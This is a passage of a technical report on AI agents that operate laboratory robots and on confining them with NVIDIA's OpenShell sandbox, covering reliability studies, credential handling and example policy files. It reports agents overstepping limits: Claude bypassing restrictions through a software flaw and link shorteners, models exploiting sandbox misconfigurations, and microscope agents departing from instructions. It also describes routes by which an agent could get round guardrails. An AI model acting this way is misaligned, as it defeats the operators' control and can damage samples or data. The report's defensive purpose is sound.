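First drafts often contained errors, but all three final scripts were valid, all three runs finished, and sequencing confirmed the correct DNA each time. The model did better in these laboratory runs than in the software test. Liu and colleagues suspect that it did not always use the simulator in that test, where simulation was optional, whereas in the laboratory the assistant kept returning the errors until none were left. A laboratory could get the same benefit by requiring simulation.

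Three successes are encouraging but weak evidence of reliability, since an agent that succeeds half the time would still succeed three times in a row one time in eight. The DNA to insert was also the kit's positive control, which the vendor supplies because it is expected to work.

Some systems have a better record of running without interruption. *AgentChemist* (2026) describes up to eight hours of titration and solid weighing without human intervention. In *From Knowledge to Action* (2026), a report on a hackathon, an agent was told to improve a liquid handler's accuracy in 60 trials. It ran all the experiments through Model Context Protocol tools, while a conventional optimisation program guided the choice of settings, such as pipetting speeds and air gaps. Completing the trials does not in itself show that the pipetting became more accurate.

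Agents have done worse on some other instruments. *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy* reports that leading models struggled with basic tasks on a microscope that senses a surface with a fine tip. Models that answered questions about materials well did not necessarily operate the microscope well, and small changes in the wording of instructions affected how they performed. The agents also sometimes departed from their instructions, which is a safety problem and a source of bad data.

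### Yeast experiments at Chalmers

In *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (2026), Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden used GPT-4o to design experiments on baker's yeast. The hypotheses mostly came from a different kind of program, which searched databases for logical patterns, such as a link between a low level of an amino acid and poor resistance to a chemical. One GPT-4o agent proposed plans, another picked the best, and a third converted it into a machine-readable file. If the file failed a check, the system tried again up to three times.

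A Hamilton liquid handler prepared the plates. Other robots grew the yeast for 20 hours and processed the samples, and a mass spectrometer measured the chemicals inside the cells. People prepared stock solutions, occasionally moved plates, carried files between computers that were not on the same network, and reviewed every plan for safety.

The study tested nine hypotheses, one of them with data from an earlier experiment. The yeast's resistance changed in the predicted direction in three cases. The amino acid also built up inside the cells, as the hypothesis assumed, in only one of these cases, which involved arginine and caffeine. In another experiment, lysine protected the yeast from high sugar levels, although it was predicted to do harm.

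An experiment that correctly refutes a bad hypothesis is a success, so three in nine is not the agent's success rate. The study included negative controls, which showed, for example, that one apparent effect of glutamine was not specific to glutamine. To judge the agent, a laboratory would need to know how many plans were faulty and how many runs stopped early, but Brunnsåker and colleagues concentrate on the biological outcomes. They mention that the language models struggled with hypotheses that combined several conditions, sometimes getting the direction of an effect wrong.

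### Protein synthesis with OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks

The largest of these tests took place at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with an automated laboratory in Boston. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had GPT-5 look for a cheaper way to make protein without living cells. The method uses an extract of bacterial cells, DNA for the desired protein, and a mixture of salts, sugars and other ingredients. The researchers chose a protein that glows green because it gives a fast and unambiguous signal, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

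GPT-5 designed 480 plates over six rounds, with 29,527 different mixtures. It decided what went into the wells, but Ginkgo's staff wrote all the protocols for the robots. A validation program checked every design against rules on the plate layout, controls, available reagents and permitted volumes. Only two plates had fundamental design flaws.

One of the two plates had too much liquid in its wells, because GPT-5 had tried to override the required volume of a buffer. On the other, the model converted nanolitres to microlitres incorrectly, and the wells contained only glucose and ribose. The robots ran this plate like any other, and it produced no protein.

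An error rate of 0.4 per cent is impressive, but it covers only designs that had already passed the checks. Smith and colleagues generated twice as many designs as they needed because some did not pass. The rate also doesn't measure how reliably GPT-5 writes protocols, because it did not write any.

Besides loading the machines, staff changed the experiment between rounds. In its notes after the first round, GPT-5 criticised the variation between wells that should have been identical, which was above 40 per cent on some plates. Staff changed several reagent solutions, and typical variation fell to 17 per cent. Before the fourth round, they also improved the DNA and the cell extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis tools and a paper describing the previous best mixture.

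The final cost was $422 per gram of protein, 40 per cent below the previous best of $698. This is a real scientific result, but it is hard to say how much of it is due to GPT-5. The $698 figure comes from another group's publication rather than a side-by-side test, and the better DNA and extract also contributed. The study does not show how well a conventional optimisation program would have done with the same number of plates. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that the work covered one protein and one production system, and that it required human oversight to improve protocols and handle reagents.

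The table below compares the four main studies. Studies on real materials still rarely include many identical repeats. *ChemWorld* (2026) attributes this to limited samples, limited instrument access and the time each experiment takes.

| Test | Who wrote the robot's instructions | Valid script or design | Completed run | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry on Big Kahuna | Agents wrote the steps, fixed code wrote the file | Files always loaded for 4 of 5 experiments | 2 of 5 experiments | No figure for reaction products |
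| DNA assembly on an Opentrons Flex | The model, with error messages from a person | 3 of 3 after corrections | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3, by sequencing |
| Yeast at Chalmers | Agents wrote the plan, fixed code wrote the pipetting list | Up to three retries, no failure rate | Data for all the new experiments | Resistance as predicted for 3 of 9 hypotheses |
| Protein synthesis at Ginkgo | Ginkgo's staff | Some designs failed validation | 480 plates | 2 plates with flawed designs, 40 per cent lower cost |

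### What this implies for Tecan's system

Without test results from Tecan, these studies are the best available guide, but a rough one. Panapitiya and colleagues write that new prompts and a different output format could adapt AutoLabs to Tecan's robots, but they tested AutoLabs only on Big Kahuna. Ginkgo used a Tecan plate reader, the Spark, for its final measurements, but that doesn't show how well an agent can operate a Tecan liquid handler.

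With a current model, Tecan's agents can probably write good scripts for common, well-documented procedures, because the skill behind the perfect scores on *ABC-Bench* is unlikely to be confined to one brand of robot. But Opentrons robots use Python and have a publicly documented programming interface, which is close to ideal for a language model. Scripts for FluentControl depend on Tecan's own commands and liquid classes, so the agents will probably make more errors at first, particularly in settings that don't produce an error message when they are wrong.

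The Ginkgo study is the best argument for letting the agent fill in values while people write and validate the method. If Tecan's system works this way, an error rate below 1 per cent seems achievable for designs that pass a strict check. At Ginkgo's rate, a laboratory running 20 plates a day would still get a flawed one about every 12 working days. This may be acceptable when screening thousands of cheap mixtures, but not when the plate holds patients' samples. Ginkgo's figure does not apply if the agent writes the whole protocol.

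Agents are most attractive to laboratories without an automation specialist, but those laboratories may also find agents hardest to use safely. In the AutoLabs tests, people without the relevant expertise made some procedures worse by answering the agent's questions. Results from ordinary users as well as Tecan's own engineers would therefore be useful.

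## Confining the agent with OpenShell

Other agents have departed from their instructions, as the microscope agents did. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of behaviour: Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. In most cases the model met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, but it also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). It did so even though it can retrain Claude, which a laboratory cannot do.

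A laboratory agent could do something similar without ill intent. Suppose the agent preparing the 96 DNA samples cannot open the folder with today's concentrations. It should stop and ask, but a resourceful agent might instead search the network for another copy, find last month's file under the same name, and plan the 96 transfers from it. An instruction not to do this helps only as long as the model follows it.

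### Enforcement outside the agent's process

OpenShell uses the operating system and a separate program to enforce a laboratory's restrictions, so forbidden actions are blocked even if the model ignores its instructions. Restrictions written into the agent's prompt work only if the model follows them. Many agent programs, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, also have their own checks. These are useful, but they run with the same permissions as the agent, and an agent that can write and run code may bypass them or break them by accident.

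In its launch post, NVIDIA calls this "out-of-process policy enforcement" and compares it to the way a web browser keeps a page in one tab from reading a page in another, whatever code the page contains. Existing agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, can run inside OpenShell without modification, so users can choose the agent and the rules largely independently.

In *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane*, a commentary from the research firm Futurum, Ashley (2026) argues that buyers should demand this design from every system that runs agents, because an agent can reason its way around internal guardrails, and malicious text or a tampered software component can subvert them. Futurum does business with companies it writes about, but the argument is sound and much older than AI agents. For example, banks don't let a teller's computer decide how much the teller may withdraw.

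NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* warns that every allowed destination is a possible way out for data. For example, if the policy lets an agent contact an outside model provider, the agent can send that provider anything it has read. NVIDIA sometimes overstates OpenShell's protection. One of its blog posts states that a confined agent cannot leak private data even if an attacker has compromised the agent.

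The sandbox's boundary also has to be set correctly. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported on a search through recent tests of unreleased models. In tests run inside the company's own sandbox tooling, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find that models had exploited various configuration mistakes, though none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. Anthropic's tooling is not OpenShell, so the result does not transfer directly, but a laboratory would probably do better to spend its time getting the policy right than worrying about unusual escapes.

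### The path of one request

OpenShell's four main parts are the gateway, the sandbox, the supervisor and the policy prover. The gateway can manage many sandboxes. It starts and stops them, stores the policies, and controls who may change those policies. To start an agent, the gateway uses ordinary infrastructure such as Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers. Docker creates one container for the agent and another for the supervisor, which enforces the network rules. The agent cannot start until the supervisor has confirmed that the boundary is in place.

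Suppose the agent needs the list of runnable methods from a small MCP server on the Fluent's Windows computer. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, the request would travel as follows:

1. The agent's program tries to open a connection to the server, and the sandbox intercepts the attempt.
2. The sandbox looks up which program made it, using the operating system's records instead of whatever name the program gives.
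3. The request goes to the supervisor over a private, authenticated channel.
4. The supervisor compares the destination, the port and the program with the policy, and adds any credential that the policy allows.
5. If a rule matches, the supervisor opens the real connection and relays the traffic. Otherwise it refuses.

The agent can reach the outside only through the private channel. Under Docker its container has no network of its own, and a virtual machine has no network device, so a program that tries to bypass the supervisor has no other connection to use. Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, relies instead on network rules in the cluster, and NVIDIA tells operators to verify that their networking software enforces them. For a laboratory with one robot, Docker is simpler and harder to misconfigure.

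OpenShell checks the calling program by recording a digital fingerprint of its file on first use and refusing the connection if the file later changes. This stops an agent from replacing an approved program with its own. But if the approved program is Python, the fingerprint covers only the Python interpreter and not the script it runs, so a rule that lets Python contact the MCP server applies to every Python script the agent writes. The server itself has to limit what those scripts can make the robot do.

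OpenShell blocks unlisted destinations from the start. A policy can also have finer rules about individual requests, such as allowing the agent to read the robot's status but not to start a run. By default, these rules run in "audit" mode, in which OpenShell logs a violation but still forwards the request. NVIDIA recommends using this mode to check that the rules are correct, then switching to "enforce". Until the laboratory switches, a forbidden start command will still reach the instrument.

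If the supervisor disconnects, the sandbox freezes the agent. The agent resumes if the supervisor returns in time, and otherwise OpenShell terminates it. This is the right behaviour for protecting data, but it does not stop the robot, so it cannot replace an interlock. FluentControl runs on its own computer and would continue any method the agent had already started. If the agent was sending commands one at a time, the robot would presumably wait for the next one while the samples warmed up on the deck. A laboratory needs a time limit in the instrument software for that case.

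In May 2026, NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* still placed the supervisor inside every sandbox, where it launched the agent as a restricted process. An agent that broke out of those restrictions would have been in the same sandbox as the supervisor, which enforced the network rules and handled the credentials. In the current design, the supervisor has its own container, or runs on the host if the agent is in a virtual machine, and the agent's side holds no real credentials for outside services. The supervisor is outside the agent's process in both designs, but the current one separates them much better.

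### File and process rules

The supervisor controls what leaves the sandbox. Inside it, OpenShell relies on two features of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that all programs must go through to open files or start other programs.

Landlock restricts access to files. A program gives the kernel a list of folders and what the program may do in each, and the kernel then refuses any other access of the types the list covers. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) explains that a program can add restrictions to itself but never remove them. Every program it starts inherits them, so a script that the agent writes and runs has the same limits as the agent.

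By default, an agent in OpenShell can read the system folders but not change them, and it can write to its working folder and a folder for temporary files. The policy has to list anything else. For the DNA job, the fixed part of a policy might look like this:

```yaml
version: 1
filesystem_policy:
  read_only: [/usr, /lib, /etc, /lab/methods]
  read_write: [/lab/plans, /tmp]
landlock:
  compatibility: hard_requirement
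process:
  run_as_user: sandbox
  run_as_group: sandbox
```

Under this policy, the agent can read the laboratory's approved methods but cannot edit them, and it saves its plans in a separate folder. If the patient records are in /lab/patients, the agent cannot open them, because the policy doesn't mention that folder.

With "hard_requirement", the sandbox does not start if OpenShell cannot apply every file rule in the policy. Under the default, "best_effort", OpenShell may start the agent anyway. It then logs a high-severity finding, but somebody has to read it. For a laboratory that handles confidential data, an occasional failed start is better than an agent running without some of its file rules.

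The second kernel feature, seccomp, filters system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. OpenShell uses it to block calls that attach new file systems, read another program's memory or load code into the kernel, among others. Attackers use these calls to break out of containers, but an agent doesn't need them to calculate volumes and write a script. Operators cannot loosen this filter. The agent also runs as an ordinary user, and OpenShell rejects any policy that would give it administrator rights.

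It is safer to run the agent as a dedicated user. Linux identifies users by number, and NVIDIA warns that an agent gets every permission its number already has on shared folders. If the agent has the same number as the account that owns the laboratory's raw data, ordinary file permissions will give it the owner's access. Landlock would still block any folder outside the policy.

The table shows which rules an operator can change while the agent is working.

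| Rules | Example for the DNA job | Changeable during a run |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Read approved methods, write plans | No, needs a new sandbox |
| Processes | No administrator rights, no access to other programs' memory | No, needs a new sandbox |
| Network | Contact the robot's MCP server | Yes |
| Credentials and AI models | Use one model provider's service | Yes |

An operator can change the network policy at any time because the supervisor looks it up whenever the agent requests a connection. The file and process rules are attached to the agent's processes in the kernel, which offers no way to loosen them. Landlock would allow tighter rules during a run, but OpenShell requires a new sandbox for any change to these rules. This is inconvenient when someone has forgotten to include a folder, but it also prevents anyone from opening up patient records to get a stuck run moving without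 first stopping the agent.

These protections have become stricter during the year. According to the June version of NVIDIA's security guide, a sandbox would by default start without any Landlock restrictions if the kernel did not support them. By November, OpenShell applied a minimum set of file restrictions in every sandbox and would not start without it. This requires Linux 6.2 or a distribution that has added the same feature to an older kernel. Earlier versions of Landlock could stop an agent from writing to a file but not from emptying it, so an agent could still erase a file of results. Tecan has not said which version of OpenShell it uses, so a laboratory should ask.

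A larger limitation for Tecan's customers is that Landlock and seccomp are Linux features, while FluentControl is a Windows program. An agent in a Linux sandbox, even one on the same computer, has separate files from FluentControl. The file rules protect the sandbox's files and any folder shared with it, but not the methods and liquid classes stored in FluentControl. Protecting those depends on the Windows program that receives the agent's requests and on the rights of the account that runs it. If that account can edit liquid classes, the agent may be able to edit them too without breaking any OpenShell rules.

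A shared folder can also undo some of the separation. If the agent can write to a folder that FluentControl automatically imports scripts from, it can deliver a script without a network request for the supervisor to check. It would be safer to have a person, or a program with strict checks, move the files.

### How rules change during a run

An agent will sometimes need to reach a destination that the policy doesn't list. OpenShell blocks the request and shows it to an operator, who can approve it. A feature called policy advisor lets the agent draft the new rule itself. It is off by default in the May version that NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes.

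For example, the agent may need the exact concentration of a DNA standard from the supplier's website. OpenShell refuses the connection and returns details such as the address, the program and the type of request. The agent then proposes a rule that lets that program read that one page. A person reviews the proposal from outside the sandbox. If they approve it, the rule takes effect without a restart and the agent tries again. If they reject it, they can explain why, for example because the rule covers the whole website, and the agent can draft a narrower one.

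The agent also submits an explanation with its proposed rule. NVIDIA has the person approve the rule and treats the explanation as supporting context. This is sensible because language models write persuasive explanations for bad requests as easily as for good ones, so a reviewer should be able to decide from the rule alone.

Policy advisor proposes only network rules, so an agent cannot use it to request access to more files. Approving a proposal also doesn't open addresses on a private network. A person must allow those in a separate edit. Most laboratory instruments have private addresses, so an agent that works with the liquid handler cannot gain access to the centrifuge through one careless approval.

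The policy prover checks proposed rules before anyone approves them. It uses formal logic to work out everything the rules allow, whereas a normal test would try a few requests and see which ones get through. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* says the prover can either establish that the permissions stay within a boundary set by the operator or find a specific action that exceeds it. For example, it flags a rule that would let the agent use a credential at a new address or send data to a service it could previously only read from.

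The prover is one of the best ideas in OpenShell, because people are bad at seeing what overlapping rules permit in combination. A laboratory can also run it separately to check a policy file before using the file. But if the agent already has permission to start runs, the prover won't flag one that uses up the last of a biopsy.

The prover also makes it possible to approve changes without human review. In May, policy advisor did not grant any access automatically. The current architecture includes automatic approval, which works only if the prover reports no findings. That is reasonable for an agent that only reads public documentation. For an agent connected to a robot, a laboratory may want a person to review every change, in which case it should check that automatic approval is off.

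People who have to approve each change stop reading the requests. NVIDIA acknowledges in its launch post that an agent which needs constant approval leaves its operator "babysitting". If an agent asks for 30 new destinations in a month and the first 29 are harmless supplier pages, the operator will have learned to click yes by the time it requests a file-sharing site. The operator may also be wearing gloves, with a half-finished plate on the deck, and approval is the fastest way to restart the run. ShoreGuard's *Approval Flow*, the manual for a separate approval interface for OpenShell, lists options to edit or reject a rule alongside an "Approve All" action, which a busy person would probably use.

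Approvals also accumulate, because an approved destination stays approved across restarts until someone destroys the sandbox and creates a new one. After six months, a sandbox could have a policy that no one would have approved as a whole.

A laboratory can reduce these problems by rehearsing the job before the first real run, seeing which destinations the agent needs, and adding the justified ones to the policy file, so that requests are rare. It can also create a new sandbox for each study, which clears old approvals, and have someone who isn't waiting for the plate decide on requests. If requests are still frequent, the agent's task is probably too broad for the policy.

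### From NVIDIA's launch to shared governance

NVIDIA launched OpenShell in March 2026, the same month as its agreement with Tecan, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It was part of NemoClaw, a package that made it easier to run OpenClaw, an assistant that works continuously without supervision. Several features designed for this kind of assistant also suit a laboratory, such as rules that an operator can change without interrupting the agent.

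At the time, Ashley considered outside security audits and working examples in regulated industries to be missing. Ashley also warned against treating NemoClaw as sufficient governance, because safety has to start with the planning and development of the agent. In a post from the first half of the year, NVIDIA still described OpenShell as an early preview. The software has changed quickly since then. NVIDIA's July release note for NemoClaw, *v0.0.85*, lists several changes that tighten the handling of credentials and the checking of downloaded files. By November, OpenShell had reached version 0.1, for which NVIDIA promises a stable release schedule.

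OpenShell's fast development is good for security but makes it harder for laboratories to validate their systems. For example, moving the supervisor to a separate container is a clear improvement, but it gives a laboratory reason to repeat every test of the installation. A clinical laboratory would want to stay on one version for months and would need security fixes for that version.

In October NVIDIA added the OpenShell Reference Architecture, a recommended combination of software and hardware. According to *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (Pogorelec, 2026), NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems run the AI models, and its Vera processors run the agents inside OpenShell. Another processor, BlueField-4, runs software called Sentry, which separately monitors the agents' behaviour. NVIDIA says that Sentry can isolate and stop an agent within milliseconds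 of an attempt to leave its software boundary, and that running it on BlueField-4 can raise the number of agents a system supports by up to 20 per cent.

The security argument for separate hardware is good. Containers share their host computer's kernel, and Landlock and seccomp are part of that kernel, so a serious kernel flaw could defeat several protections at once. A monitor on another processor would still work. A virtual machine also helps because it has its own kernel, and it costs a laboratory far less than new servers. Tecan does not mention BlueField-4, and OpenShell doesn't need it. The speed claim matters less for pipetting, because a run that has already started will continue after Sentry has stopped the agent.

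Pogorelec also reports that the architecture supports Windows through Microsoft Execution Containers. This could eventually let an agent run under OpenShell's control in the same operating system as FluentControl. Running on Windows would need different protections from the Linux ones described above, and the two sets may not be equivalent.

In *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure*, Barkley (2026) announced on 10 November that NVIDIA was contributing OpenShell to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a nonprofit within the Linux Foundation that looks after widely used infrastructure software such as Kubernetes. OpenShell enters at the foundation's earliest stage, called "Sandbox", which is unrelated to the sandboxes that hold agents. Under this arrangement, the organisations that build OpenShell into their products will govern it.

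This is reassuring for a laboratory, whose instruments may stay in service for ten years or more, because other companies could continue the software if NVIDIA stopped developing it, and anyone can inspect the code. Barkley says that hundreds of organisations have used OpenShell and that the project has received tens of thousands of contributions in less than a year. Many people have therefore probably looked at the code, but these figures don't show whether any of them looked for security flaws.

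On 1 December, the day before Tecan's announcement, NVIDIA named ten American adopters: CrowdStrike, Databricks, EY, IBM, Nous Research, Palantir, Perplexity, Rockwell Automation, ServiceNow and Skild AI. Most of them work with software and data. Rockwell, which makes industrial control systems, and Skild AI, which develops AI for robots, are more like Tecan because their products also move physical things. Banks including BBVA and Santander were exploring the reference architecture in October, according to Pogorelec. An adopter may have anything from a pilot project to a finished product, so the list is little evidence of how well OpenShell withstands an attack. The two things Ashley found lacking in March are still worth requesting from Tecan: an outside security audit of the version it supplies, and a customer in a regulated laboratory willing to discuss it.

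## Giving the agent credentials and connections

By default, an agent in a new OpenShell sandbox cannot contact anything, not even an AI model. Somebody has to decide which systems the agent needs and what it may do in each. Tecan does not say who chooses the approved destinations or whether the product comes with a ready-made policy. Laboratories will probably have to do at least some of this work themselves.

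### What each task needs

It is easier to start from a single task than from a list of everything the agent might find useful. The table shows the systems in a typical automated laboratory and the least access an agent needs to dilute the plate of 96 DNA samples.

| System | Access for the DNA job | Access to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Sample database | Read concentrations and volumes for one plate | Other plates, patients' names, any changes |
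| Instrument computer | Simulate and submit plans, and start approved ones, on one robot | Approving plans, editing methods or liquid classes |
| File store | Read approved methods, write to one results folder | Other studies' data |
| AI model provider | Send requests to one model | Account settings, stored files, other models |
| Analytics cloud, such as Introspect | None | Everything |

An agent that looks for worn parts in the robots needs almost the opposite permissions. It should be able to read the analytics cloud but not start a run. Two agents in separate sandboxes are safer than one agent with both sets of permissions, which could do things that neither job requires, such as repeating a run because an error record looked suspicious.

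OpenShell can restrict which address in the sample database the agent reads, but it passes on the whole response, including any patients' names. The database should therefore return only the well, the concentration, the remaining volume and whether the sample is replaceable. If it can't, a small web service in front of it can remove everything else from the response.

### How OpenShell supplies a credential

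The agent normally doesn't hold the real password, key or token it uses. According to NVIDIA's *Providers*, an administrator stores this secret in OpenShell, in a record called a provider. When the sandbox starts, OpenShell gives the agent a meaningless placeholder. The agent puts the placeholder in its request, and the supervisor replaces it with the real secret just before forwarding the request. If the agent prints its settings or sends them to somebody, it reveals only the placeholder.

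OpenShell makes two checks before the swap. The network policy must allow the program to contact the destination, and the credential's own list of addresses must include the destination's host, port and path. Approving a new website therefore doesn't allow it to receive any of the laboratory's tokens. If an operator has approved a supplier's website and the agent mistakenly sends it the placeholder for the sample database, OpenShell rejects the request with the reason "credential_endpoint_mismatch". NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* warns operators not to respond by widening the network policy. They should add the address to the credential's list only if that service is meant to receive the token.

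In the earlier version of OpenShell that NVIDIA's *Providers v2* covers, the credential's own list did not yet restrict which requests could receive the real token, so an agent could have sent the database token to a different approved website by including the placeholder in a request. This is another reason to ask Tecan which version of OpenShell it supplies.

Some secrets can still reach the agent:

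- OpenShell does not alter the replies that services send. If an older laboratory system answers a login with a session token, the agent gets a working session token.
- OpenShell hides only the credentials that somebody has stored in it. Many laboratories have old scripts with a database password written in them, and an agent that can read the script can read the password.
- OpenShell can insert credentials only into web requests. If the sample database accepts only direct database connections, the agent has to hold the password itself, and OpenShell cannot distinguish a query from a deletion.

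A small web service with read-only access to the database would solve the last problem, because the service would hold the password. By default, OpenShell does not combine a stored credential with traffic it cannot inspect. An operator can override this with the "allow_uninspected_credentials" setting, but for a sample database the web service is worth the extra work.

Short-lived tokens are better than permanent ones if the service supports them. The gateway can keep the long-term secret and use it to obtain temporary tokens. One sample configuration from NVIDIA limits each token to an hour and renews it five minutes before it expires. The agent can then work overnight without anyone renewing its access, and a stolen token soon becomes useless. If renewal fails, OpenShell refuses the expired token, so the laboratory needs a plan for losing database access during an unattended run.

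This arrangement puts many of the laboratory's secrets in one place. Anyone who can administer the gateway could give an agent access to all of them, so the gateway needs proper logins. NVIDIA provides an option to allow unauthenticated users, but warns against exposing a gateway that uses it to a shared network.

### Rules for programs, destinations and requests

A network rule lists one or more destinations and the programs that may contact them. Every program in a rule can reach every destination in it, so a program that reads the sample database and one that contacts the AI model should have separate rules.

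When a rule lists a program, OpenShell also accepts connections from any program that the listed program has started. If the rule lists the agent itself, every script and tool the agent runs gets the same access. A laboratory can narrow this access by instead listing a small compiled program that only fetches plate data.

For web services, a rule can also restrict the method and the path. The method is the type of request. GET normally reads something, POST submits something, PATCH changes part of a record and DELETE removes a record. The path is the part of the web address after the host name. NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* lists three ready-made levels of access. "Read-only" covers GET and two other methods that normally change nothing, "read-write" adds POST, PUT and PATCH, and "full" allows everything.

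These levels work as intended only if the service uses the methods in the usual way. Some older devices start an action when a program merely opens a web address. "Read-only" access would let the agent start a run on such a device.

Wildcards in paths may also match more than people expect, because an asterisk can stand for several levels of a path. A rule for `/plates/*` covers both `/plates/P0412/concentrations` and `/plates/P0412/patients`. For one plate, writing out the full path is safer.

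OpenShell's rules for an MCP server can allow some tools and block others, but they can't yet check the inputs the agent gives an allowed tool. For example, OpenShell can let the agent submit a plan and prevent it from deleting a method, but it can't tell whether the plan transfers 12.5 µL or 125 µL. The MCP server or the instrument software has to check those inputs.

OpenShell allows connections to an instrument's private address if the policy gives the exact host name, but it always blocks the address a computer uses to contact itself. People who install OpenShell on the same computer as the service it needs to reach therefore have to use the computer's network name instead of "localhost".

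Changing the network rules while an agent is working closes connections that OpenShell opened under the old rules. Most programs reconnect automatically, but an agent sending pipetting commands one at a time could lose its place in the sequence, so it is best to change the rules between runs.

### Local and outside models

An agent sends its model much of what it reads, so the choice of model also determines where the laboratory's data goes. NVIDIA has changed how OpenShell handles requests to models. NVIDIA's *Inference Routing* describes a design in which the agent can contact an outside provider directly, if the network rules allow it, or send its requests to a special address, `inference.local`. For requests to that address, OpenShell removes any key the agent supplied, adds the real one, and replaces the requested model with the one the operator chose. All the sandboxes on a gateway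 share that model.

The current security guide treats a model provider like any other destination that needs a credential. A sandbox has no access to the provider until an operator adds both the credential and a matching network rule, and the choice of model stays in the agent's own settings. This makes it easier to give different agents different providers. But a rule for a provider's address may not restrict the agent to one model, because rules on methods and paths do not check the request body, which is where the widely used OpenAI format puts the model's name.

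If a laboratory has tested its agent with one model, a different model could make different mistakes. The simplest way to keep the agent on the tested model is to run a local server that offers only that model. This also keeps the data on site, but the laboratory has to provide the hardware and may have to accept a less capable model.

A model reached through a local address may still run in the cloud. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, also offers cloud models, whose names end in ":cloud" according to NVIDIA. The agent would contact the same local server under the same network rule in either case. If the data must stay in the building, somebody has to check which models the server offers and block the server's own internet access.

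### A policy for the DNA dilution

The policy below covers the DNA job. Its host names, program names and plate number are made up. The Landlock and process settings would stay the same as in the earlier example.

```yaml
version: 1
filesystem_policy:
  read_only: [/usr, /lib, /etc, /lab/methods]
  read_write: [/lab/results/P0412, /tmp]
network_policies:
  sample_database:
    endpoints:
      - host: samples.lab.example
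        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow:
              method: GET
              path: /plates/P0412/concentrations
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/local/bin/fetch-plate
  fluent:
    endpoints:
      - host: fluent1.lab.example
        port: 443
        path: /mcp
        protocol: mcp
        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow:
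              method: initialize
          - allow:
              method: notifications/initialized
          - allow:
              method: tools/list
          - allow:
              method: tools/call
              tool:
                any: [simulate_plan, submit_plan, start_approved_plan]
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/local/bin/lab-agent
  model:
    endpoints:
      - host: model.lab.example
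        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow:
              method: POST
              path: /v1/chat/completions
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/local/bin/lab-agent
```

The agent can read one plate's concentrations, use three tools on one robot, and send requests to a model server that offers one model. It saves its results in a folder for that plate. It can also change or delete anything in that folder, so the folder should start out empty, and a separate program should copy the finished results to permanent storage.

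The three MCP entries before the robot's tools let the agent connect and see which tools exist. OpenShell cannot limit the start tool to plans that a person has approved, so the MCP server must enforce that limit.

The agent begins the job by running `fetch-plate`, which sends a GET request for the plate's concentrations with the placeholder in place of the database token. The supervisor confirms that the program, host, port, method and path match the first network rule. It then checks that the database token's own list includes this address, inserts the real token and forwards the request. The database returns the 96 values.

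The agent might then notice that the concentration for well C4 looks wrong and try to correct it in the database. If `fetch-plate` supports updates, it would send a PATCH request to `/plates/P0412/wells/C4`. The program and host are the same as before, but no rule allows that method or path. OpenShell returns an error describing the violation, and the database never receives the request or the token. The agent should report the suspicious value to the scientist.

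In "audit" mode, OpenShell would forward the request anyway, but a read-only database token would still prevent the change. Both restrictions are worth having because people make mistakes in policy files.

The policy file may not contain every rule, because OpenShell can automatically add network rules when an operator attaches a stored credential. If the credential's profile allows "read-write" access to the entire database, the agent gets that access in addition to what the file allows. Reviewers should therefore check the combined rules for a sandbox with `openshell policy get <name> --full`.

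### Mistakes that give too much access

The agent should have its own database account, with only the rights in the table above. Sharing an administrator account is probably the most tempting shortcut, because it already exists and works everywhere. OpenShell hides the administrator's password from the agent, but the agent still gets an administrator's rights in the database, within whatever the network rules allow. With a shared account, the database's history also can't show whether the agent or a technician changed a record. The same rule applies to the Windows account that runs the robot's MCP server.

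People also write rules for a whole domain to avoid listing each computer. A rule for `*.lab.example` would cover the sample database and the Fluent, but also every other robot in that domain and any server added later. OpenShell reduces this risk somewhat by rejecting very broad patterns such as `*.com` and by requiring a separate list of permitted private addresses for wildcard rules. An operator can defeat the second protection by permitting the laboratory's entire address range.

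Write access to the sample database is particularly risky. If the agent miscalculates a concentration and saves it there, its plan will agree with the database, and a person comparing the two will see nothing wrong. The next agent or technician to use the plate will also start from the wrong number. When a job requires saving new measurements, the agent should add them as separate entries and leave the originals unchanged.

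A careless rule can give the agent write access by accident. If a rule for an ordinary web service omits the `protocol` line, OpenShell checks the program, host and port but allows any method and path. NVIDIA lists this first among common mistakes.

OpenShell controls only traffic from its own sandboxes, so an agent that reaches the instrument by another route can bypass even a good policy. For example, if a scientist runs another copy of the agent on a laptop, and the Fluent's MCP server accepts connections from any computer on the network, that copy can use every tool the server offers. The firewall on the Fluent's computer should accept connections to the MCP server only from OpenShell, and the server should also require a credential.

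An approved system can also give the agent a second route to a blocked action. Suppose the policy blocks the tool that starts the robot but lets the agent submit jobs to the laboratory's scheduling software. If the scheduler starts jobs automatically, the agent can still run the robot. Whoever approves a connection should first find out what the connected system can control.

Two rules for the same server can also conflict. An ordinary web rule might permit a request that calls a tool the MCP rule blocks. OpenShell now rejects updates that would create this overlap, but according to NVIDIA it does not change existing policies that already contain it, so a laboratory should check its older policies by hand.

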